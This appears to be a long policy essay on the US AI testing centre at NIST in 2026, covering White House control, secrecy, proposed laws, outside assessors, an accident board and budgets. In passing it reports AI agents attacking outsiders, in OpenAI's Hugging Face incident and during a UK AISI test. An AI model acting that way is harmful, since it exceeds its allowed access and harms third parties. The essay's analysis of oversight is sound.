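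On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of those involved and the legal authority for the process. Allen (2026), writing for the plaintiff in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that no law authorises the process and that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The second claim goes beyond the text of the order, which disclaims any licensing power. While the framework remains secret, it is hard to check whether officials observe that limit.

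A White House spokesperson told reporters that the government need not broadcast a document to everyone just because it is unclassified, TechRadar reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined on 30 October to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

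Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records (60 pages) it withheld. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partner names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

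The earliest of those 28 records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were evidently approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. There are good reasons to hide a classified threshold or a customer list, but it is much harder to see why the basic terms of participation should be secret. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the exemptions by early November.

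### From the Commerce Department to the White House

In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. These subjects overlap heavily with the centre's.

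On 12 October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. On 8 November AP reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

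The two stories describe a change in the same direction but differ on its form. An informal arrangement may be worse than an open transfer. When a minister formally orders a testing body to drop a report, the order leaves a document that a court or committee can request. If the instruction comes in a phone call to someone who officially still works for NIST, NIST's director remains answerable for a decision he may not have made.

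### What closeness to power can add

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so its staff know what a serious attack looks like. Cyber ranges like those UK AISI uses only roughly imitate real networks. If a model finds a route into a power company's control system, NSA specialists may be able to tell whether it used a well-known technique or one that only a few governments could have carried out. NIST's testers would need access to classified information to make the same judgement. Testing in secret also keeps test questions out of training data and gives defenders time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it.

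A finding is also more useful to people who can act on it. Under the June order, CISA must issue binding directives to protect civilian federal systems, and the Treasury must run a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws. A measurement laboratory has no such powers. With a 30-day window, it also matters whether a bad result reaches a decision-maker in an afternoon or must first pass through NIST and the Commerce Department.

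Supporters of the new arrangement told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, but the extra money had not appeared by November. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

A security agency may not have staff to spare either. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

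### What it can cost

Secrecy makes it harder for users such as hospitals to choose a model, because they can't read classified assessments. The June order lets agencies share their findings with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and security officials will judge what is appropriate. They may withhold findings for reasons that have little to do with a hospital's needs, such as wanting to use a new capability themselves.

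The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses instead on the lack of outside review. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model crosses it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

Mistakes are likely near any threshold. Suppose a classified test has 100 independent tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 50. A model whose true success rate is 45% should fall below the line, but it has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 by luck. If a second laboratory ran an equivalent test with fresh tasks, the chance of both results being wrong would be about 3%. But requiring a model to reach 50 on both tests would miss more models that should be covered. A model with a true rate of 55% would be missed about 25% of the time instead of 13%. It therefore makes more sense to run a second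 test and look again if the two results disagree.

A technical body can accept the NSA's word on a point it should have checked, as happened with Dual_EC. And the closer the testers are to the president's staff, the easier it is for those staff to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result for this reason. But the White House reportedly removed a director because of his old job at Anthropic, and Anthropic could reasonably wonder how the same officials would treat its next model.

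Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. El Comercio printed his comments in Spanish, in a fuller version of AP's story.

The arguments for keeping government testing close to the security agencies and the White House are much stronger for classified cyber tests than for anything else. The NSA can run those tests without deciding whether the centre may publish a comparison of chatbots, and the president can receive prompt briefings without supervising the centre's staff. Budd wanted the two agencies to work together in roughly this way.

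### Putting the centre into law

The Senate's main proposal is the Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced on 26 February by Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. It is a new version of the bill that Ted Cruz opposed in 2024, and it too would give the centre a basis in law.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would also require NIST to develop teams that attack and defend AI systems, cybersecurity toolkits, and standards for detecting and watermarking synthetic content. It would require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. It would make technical experts easier to hire, which addresses NIST's oldest weakness in this field. Temporary fellows would be subject to oversight and audits, which may reassure those who worried about outside influence in 2023. The bill would also bar entities under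 a foreign adversary's control from using NIST's resources.

The bill would also do a good deal to promote AI. It would create prize competitions, release at least 20 curated datasets and have Congress's auditor look for regulations that hinder AI innovation.

None of these terms would have prevented most of what happened in 2026. A centre with a statute can still lose its director, and officials can tell it to stop publishing, unless Congress addresses those two points directly. Even a clear legal duty to test frontier models would help only if Congress also said whether the NSA could take over the work.

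In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Most Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws, so the two tried to pass it in pieces. The Science Committee took up a narrower measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in the last week of June. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, members hoped to strengthen it with amendments, but a procedural rule prevented them from formally introducing any.

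Bills that don't pass by early January lapse with the old Congress. In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a law that limits the White House's control of testing will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. It may be most likely to pass as part of a bill that presidents are reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill, which Congress used to instruct NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework.

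### Outside assessors for a classified test

The Federation of American Scientists proposes leaving the classified tests with the security agencies and adding a second group of assessors. The Pentagon would choose them from its federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements and accept limits on outside work. The candidates include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

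An assessor would examine a model and report its findings, but the agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP works in a similar way for cloud services. NIST would also take on the job of publishing criteria for who can be a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A small water company could then find out why it had failed to qualify and what to change.

The proposal deals well with dependence on developers, because the research centres don't rely on AI companies' fees, but less well with dependence on the government. An assessor whose main customer is the Pentagon may hesitate to tell a Pentagon agency that it misjudged a model. MITRE also runs NIST's two centres for spreading AI in industry, so it would need to keep that work separate from its assessments. Assessors' independence would be better protected if they could send a dissenting report to the intelligence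 committees of Congress, whose members can read classified material.

The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money. With only 30 days available, the assessor would have to work alongside the NSA instead of waiting for it to finish.

### A duty to publish and a protected director

Under freedom of information law, the public got an index of 30 documents but not the documents themselves. Congress could specifically require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date. The five senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, and the summaries could work the same way. Officials who wanted to withhold a summary could be required to sign a written reason, send it to Congress and renew it every few months. This would make a quiet halt like the one in June much harder.

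Trump's Action Plan asked the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", so officials could stop publication without breaching that instruction. A strict duty to publish might lead some developers to stop lending the centre their unreleased models. To reduce that risk, the duty could apply only once a model is on sale and exempt details that would help an attacker. Companies that still refused would know that the centre could test the public version.

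A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would have helped Burns, but the courts might strike it down. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that Congress could not shield the single head of a powerful regulator from dismissal by the president. That ruling arguably doesn't extend to the centre's director, a more junior official who makes no rules and fines nobody. Congress could reduce the legal risk by allowing dismissal but requiring the president to give Congress a written reason in advance.

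For most of 2026 the practical problem was that nobody held the job permanently, and protection from dismissal doesn't help when a post is empty. A deadline for appointing a successor, or a career deputy who takes over automatically, would do more about that than any such protection.

### An accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Congress separated it fully from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. It has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Manufacturers help its staff establish the facts but don't take part in deciding the cause.

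After the Hugging Face attack, a similar board for AI could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the agents' logs, questioned its engineers and published a single account of what happened. Companies might speak more freely to it than to a regulator, particularly if Congress copied the rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board could also investigate government testers, which shouldn't be the only judges of their own accidents. In 2026, UK AISI's own agents attacked outsiders during a routine test.

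The Cyber Safety Review Board was a partial attempt to copy the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). President Biden created it by executive order, and it studied major hacks until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A statute would have made the dismissals harder but might not have prevented them. In May 2025 Trump removed a member of the NTSB, which Congress created by statute, before the member's term ended.

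An accident board would not replace testing, since it starts work after something has gone wrong. It would also need a steady supply of reports. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents, and that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI accidents as they happen. The caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government. It can ask good questions, but it may not get satisfactory answers, as Casar did not when he asked his.

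### Private auditors

At the White House in September, the heads of leading AI companies promised to evaluate their models internally, hire independent external auditors and have their boards oversee the process. The accord is voluntary, and AP notes that the administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

Private auditors could be numerous, specialised and quick, and a president can't sack them. But the developer under examination pays them, so it can choose the auditor, limit what it sees and decline to renew the contract after an unfavourable report. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, wondered in AP's longer story what role would be left for government testers if companies set up their own evaluations and also hired outsiders.

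One answer is that someone has to check the auditors' work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told AP that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents behave, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent bought the right ticket, so they can miss a serious error along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong website. Two auditors with different methods could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent and both satisfy the accord.

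State laws could make some of these promises legally binding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for the risk of AI systems helping to build their successors with little human involvement.

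If Congress or the states make audits compulsory, NIST would be well placed to write the methods and accredit the auditors, as it does for laboratories that test encryption products. The work would be public and routine, and it would not require the NSA's classified information or the president's attention.

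## What governments have paid, and the 2026 dispute over how much is enough

The White House took control of the US centre in 2026 but did not change its small budget. Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount for each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

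### Three years at $10 million

For 2025, NIST requested $47.7 million for AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to provide the full amount. Congress largely repeated its 2024 funding levels, so the centre's funding stayed at $10 million.

The appropriations committees set the 2026 sum in a joint explanatory statement, which explains how agencies should divide their money. According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures for 2026, with $56 million for AI and $11 million for the centre.

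Congress raised NIST's total funding for 2026 by $690 million, or 60%, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that funding for the agency's own research fell by $13 million. The new total included $663 million in earmarks, which is money for outside projects that legislators choose. The Trump administration had requested a cut of $325 million, complaining that NIST had funded teaching materials with a "radical climate agenda", as MeriTalk reported.

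The table gives the main amounts in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US centre | 10 | 10 | Up to 10 | 27 | No separate sum |
| NIST's own research, including the centre | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Building repairs and upkeep | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
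| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |

### The request and the bills for 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to give the centre $27 million for 2027, well over twice its existing funding. It also proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by 53.8%, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing. Most of the cut would come from dropping the earmarks and ending a programme that helps small manufacturers, but NIST's own laboratories would also lose money.

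Those cuts would weaken the case for having the centre at NIST. Fundamental and applied measurement science, the agency's speciality, would lose about a fifth of its budget, and biotechnology would lose 35%. The centre tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, so it is useful to have biologists at the same agency.

NIST planned to spend $11 million of the $16 million increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research, published evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029.

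The House Appropriations Committee took up its own bill on 13 May, and accounts differ on how much it would cut from NIST. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* gives a cut of $119 million. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) gives a cut of $119 million for research and $160 million for the agency.

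Both are right. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1 billion for research, but $274.6 million of that is earmarks. The remaining $725.4 million is $118.5 million less than in 2026. Money for buildings would also fall by $40.2 million, which brings the cut to $158.7 million. The cut is $547 million if earmarks are counted in both years.

The first figure matters most to the centre, because its money comes from the research account. The bill's paragraphs on NIST set no sum for the centre. The House would provide about $4 million less for research than the White House requested, so if NIST still gave the centre the full $27 million, other laboratories would have to absorb the shortfall.

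The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft bill is dated 12 November. In the opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms but does not specify an amount.

Congress had not agreed on a budget when the financial year began on 1 October, so agencies were running on a stopgap law. The law was due to expire on 11 December and talks were still under way, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, which leaves no money for an expansion.

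### $20 million or $100 million

Meanwhile, the House Science Committee was debating the centre's longer-term funding. Its bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". On 25 June he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

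Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He again conceded that the right number wasn't clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

The bill's $20 million was less than the $27 million the White House had requested two months earlier. Congress sometimes appropriates more than it has authorised, but a low authorisation makes it easier for the appropriations committees to provide no more than that.

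Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte replied that the true cost would be "closer to $100 million a year" and cited OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, made the day before, as a reason for urgency. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have voted for his amendment, and neither party's leaders on the committee were defending $10 million.

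NIST's budget submission allows a rough check on Obernolte's number. The agency wants $16 million for 34 new posts and the equipment and contracts to support them. At that rate, raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $100 million would pay for nearly 190 new posts, making it about the size of Britain's institute.

### Britain's larger budget

Britain began in 2023 with £100 million for its taskforce, and UK AISI has since advertised funding of £66 million a year. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American centre's, which would make the British budget about $80 million. That is fairly close to £66 million at recent exchange rates.

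The British institute has at least three times as many staff as the US centre, and the funding gap is wider still. The British institute spends part of its budget on research grants, including a contribution to the Alignment Project that pays for scientists who work elsewhere.

The comparison also leaves out much American spending, so "eight times" fairly describes the gap between the two testing units but not between the two countries' efforts. NIST has about $45 million a year for AI work outside the centre, and the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have their own budgets. Britain's institute spends less than one and a half times NIST's total AI budget.

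The British money isn't guaranteed either, because ministers can cut it at the next spending round.

### What an evaluation costs

The US centre had $30 million for 2024 to 2026 and had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, which works out to at most $0.75 million per evaluation. This is a crude upper limit on the centre's own spending, and the real average was probably much lower.

The $30 million also had to cover guidance, standards work and international meetings. The centre could not have spent all of it by May, when more than four months of the 2026 financial year remained. If it spent the 2026 money evenly over the year, it had spent about $27 million in total by the end of May, or $0.67 million per evaluation.

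The ceiling excludes the cost of the models and engineers' time that developers supplied, the staff that other agencies lent, and the help that universities gave in building tests. An average also hides large differences, because rerunning an existing test on a new model may take days, while building a new test can take months.

NIST's plans for 2027 imply a cost per published report well above $0.75 million. Without the increase, the centre would publish four reports on a budget of $11 million, or $2.75 million each. The increase would add four reports for another $16 million, or $4 million each. These figures include the cost of the centre's private evaluations, which outnumber the published ones. They suggest that counting published reports is a poor way to judge value for money, because a centre could meet the target with eight quick comparisons and no difficult research.

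### Pay and staff

Less than a third of the planned increase would go to pay and benefits. NIST's submission lists most of the new scientists and engineers at $143,913 or $169,279 a year, depending on grade. These are good salaries for American public servants, but a frontier AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much.

Kratsios told the committee that the people who can test these models could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", short spells in government. Recent experience in a company is useful to a testing team, and people may accept a lower salary for two years when they wouldn't for ten. But if everyone stayed two years, a team of 34 would have to replace 17 people each year, and many of its members would be testing models made by their previous or next employer.

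Higher pay would be worth its cost. Giving 30 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is more than half the centre's present budget but only 22% of $27 million. Britain already pays some of its testers an allowance above the normal civil-service scale. The US Senate's bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The cap in the House bill would limit the centre's use of such an authority.

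The planned posts show some gaps. Two of the 34 are for specialists in offensive cyber work. No job title mentions biology or chemistry, although two posts are for physical scientists and some of the AI researchers might have the right background.

Hiring is also harder when people doubt that the job will last. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, recent hires with few job protections. The institute had many of them because it was barely a year old.

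NIST's figures don't list the centre's losses separately, but they show many unfilled posts at the agency. In 2025 its research account had 2,675 posts and the equivalent of 2,218 full-time staff. NIST cut the number of posts to 2,450 for 2026. AI was an exception, gaining 12 posts, but in 2025 it had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff for 81 posts.

### Computing and buildings

Testing a model costs far less than training one, but the cost rises quickly when the model is an agent that works for hours. Suppose a cyber test allows 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and the developer charges $10 per million. Each attempt would cost $1,000, so ten attempts on each of 20 simulated networks would cost $200,000. Comparing five models this way would cost $1 million, a tenth of the US centre's annual budget.

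A tester short of money will run fewer or shorter attempts. Running fewer widens the margin of error, but shortening them is worse because it can make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of an attacker willing to pay for longer ones.

In 2023 a National Academies panel warned that many of NIST's facilities were in poor condition. Gates and Szakal report that recurring costs now take about $57 million a year from the agency's facilities budget. In 2026 that left $71 million for work such as replacing roofs and starting to modernise the heating and cooling plant at the agency's main site in Maryland. Both the White House and the House committee would cut the facilities budget to $87.8 million in 2027, leaving about $31 million for such work.

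Buildings in poor repair affect AI testers less than scientists whose instruments need a steady temperature, because testers can rent computers elsewhere. That is harder for classified work, which needs secure rooms, and the money for those rooms is the same money needed to fix leaking roofs.

### Taxpayers or developers

The argument for public money is strongest where everyone can use the result, as with a test method. Public money also pays for tests of companies that would never agree to be customers, such as DeepSeek. The drawback is that Congress votes on the funding every year and can keep it flat while the work multiplies, as it did from 2024 to 2026.

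Developers could pay instead, through fees. The Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, already works this way. The House bill would let it spend $5.16 billion in 2027, and the committee expected fees from patent and trademark applicants to cover all of it. Congress still sets the spending limit, so applicants don't decide the office's budget.

The closest precedent in safety testing is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines, because reviews were slow and the agency lacked staff. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditor. The fee for a full application with clinical data is now about $4.7 million.

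Congress allowed the fees only if it maintained its own funding, so that they would add to public money instead of replacing it. In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions, and it negotiates the programme with industry every five years. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data. Until 2002 the agency also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs for harm after they went on sale, which mattered more to patients than to the companies paying the fees.

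A similar fee would work badly for the US centre as it stands. Drug companies pay because they can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval. An AI developer can release a model without any government test, so a fee of several million dollars would give it a reason to skip the test. Congress would have to make either the test or the payment compulsory.

A levy on large developers would avoid this problem if each had to pay whether or not it took part. If the five companies that had testing agreements in May 2026 split the bill equally, each would pay $5.4 million a year for a $27 million budget, or $20 million a year for a $100 million budget. Companies of their size could afford either amount.

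With so few companies paying, each would expect some influence. If they could withhold the money, losing one company would cut the budget by a fifth. It would be safer to set the levy by law, have the Treasury collect it, and let Congress decide what the centre may spend. American developers could fairly complain that they were paying for tests of Chinese rivals, but they would also benefit from those tests, which have mostly shown American models ahead.

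### Gifts of money, access and computing

Philanthropic donors can act faster than Congress, and a foundation with no shares in an AI company has less reason to want a flattering result. But it may have strong views about which risks matter, and that was part of the worry about RAND's donors in 2023. A donor that pays for tests of biological risks but not bias sets the agency's priorities, even if it never interferes with a result.

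A foundation could reduce the problem by pooling gifts so that no one donor paid for a particular test. The EPIC Act, a bill first introduced in 2024, would create a foundation to raise private money for NIST, like those that already support federal health agencies. Pooling works less well if most donors share the same outlook or if AI companies are among them.

The companies already give the US centre free access to unreleased models, which is more valuable than most grants. No budget would let the centre buy this access if a developer refused it. A government could pay to replace free computing, however, and it has good reason to. A developer that provides the computing also decides how many attempts the testers can make, so it could make its model look safer by providing less.

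When one company gives the centre more computing for tests than its rivals do, the results are hard to compare. A model tested with ten times as many attempts will probably look more dangerous, although the difference may come from the testing. If the centre pays for its own computing, it can test every model under the same limits, including models from companies that would rather not help.

### Objections to spending more

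In 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, and NIST committed $38.2 million of it, or 75%. The centre's critics can point to the remainder, and a legislator might reasonably ask why the agency needs more.

The federal hiring freeze that President Trump imposed in January 2025 explains at least part of this, because an agency can't spend its full salary budget if it can't recruit. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, $14 million more than Congress provided that year. The objection would be much stronger if NIST failed to do so after the freeze had ended.

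Obernolte admits that nobody knows the right amount, which is a reason to grow in stages. The White House's $27 million comes with a list of posts, while no comparable plan supports the $100 million figure. A new unit that received ten times its budget in one year would probably waste some of the money. It might also hire whoever was available, and a weak AI testing team can do harm by reassuring people about a dangerous model.

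Spending more would also duplicate work if the NSA, private auditors and the companies ran the same tests. Some overlap is useful because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but paying three teams to build nearly identical cyber ranges is harder to defend. Congress could reduce the waste by requiring agencies to share test software and facilities where secrecy allows.

The halt in publication came two months after NIST asked for $5 million for research and published evaluations, so Congress has no assurance that twice the money would produce twice as many reports. The centre still published about four evaluations in the 2026 financial year, the same number that NIST expected for 2027 without an increase.

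Private tests and secret briefings can still be worth paying for. But if the work mainly serves security agencies, it makes more sense to fund it from their budgets than from a standards body's research account.

NIST's budget submission describes another obstacle, a government-wide policy that bars agencies from using federal money to publish research results unless a statute specifically requires it or an agency approves it in advance. The policy is aimed at journal fees, and NIST can post a report on its own website for almost nothing. Still, a legal duty to publish would remove any doubt about whether NIST may spend money on publication.

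Congress could also provide the $11 million for rapid testing at once and hold back the $5 million for research and publication until the centre had released summaries of its recent evaluations. The appropriations committees attach such conditions to many programmes, so they could do it in the 2027 budget without waiting for a separate law on the centre.
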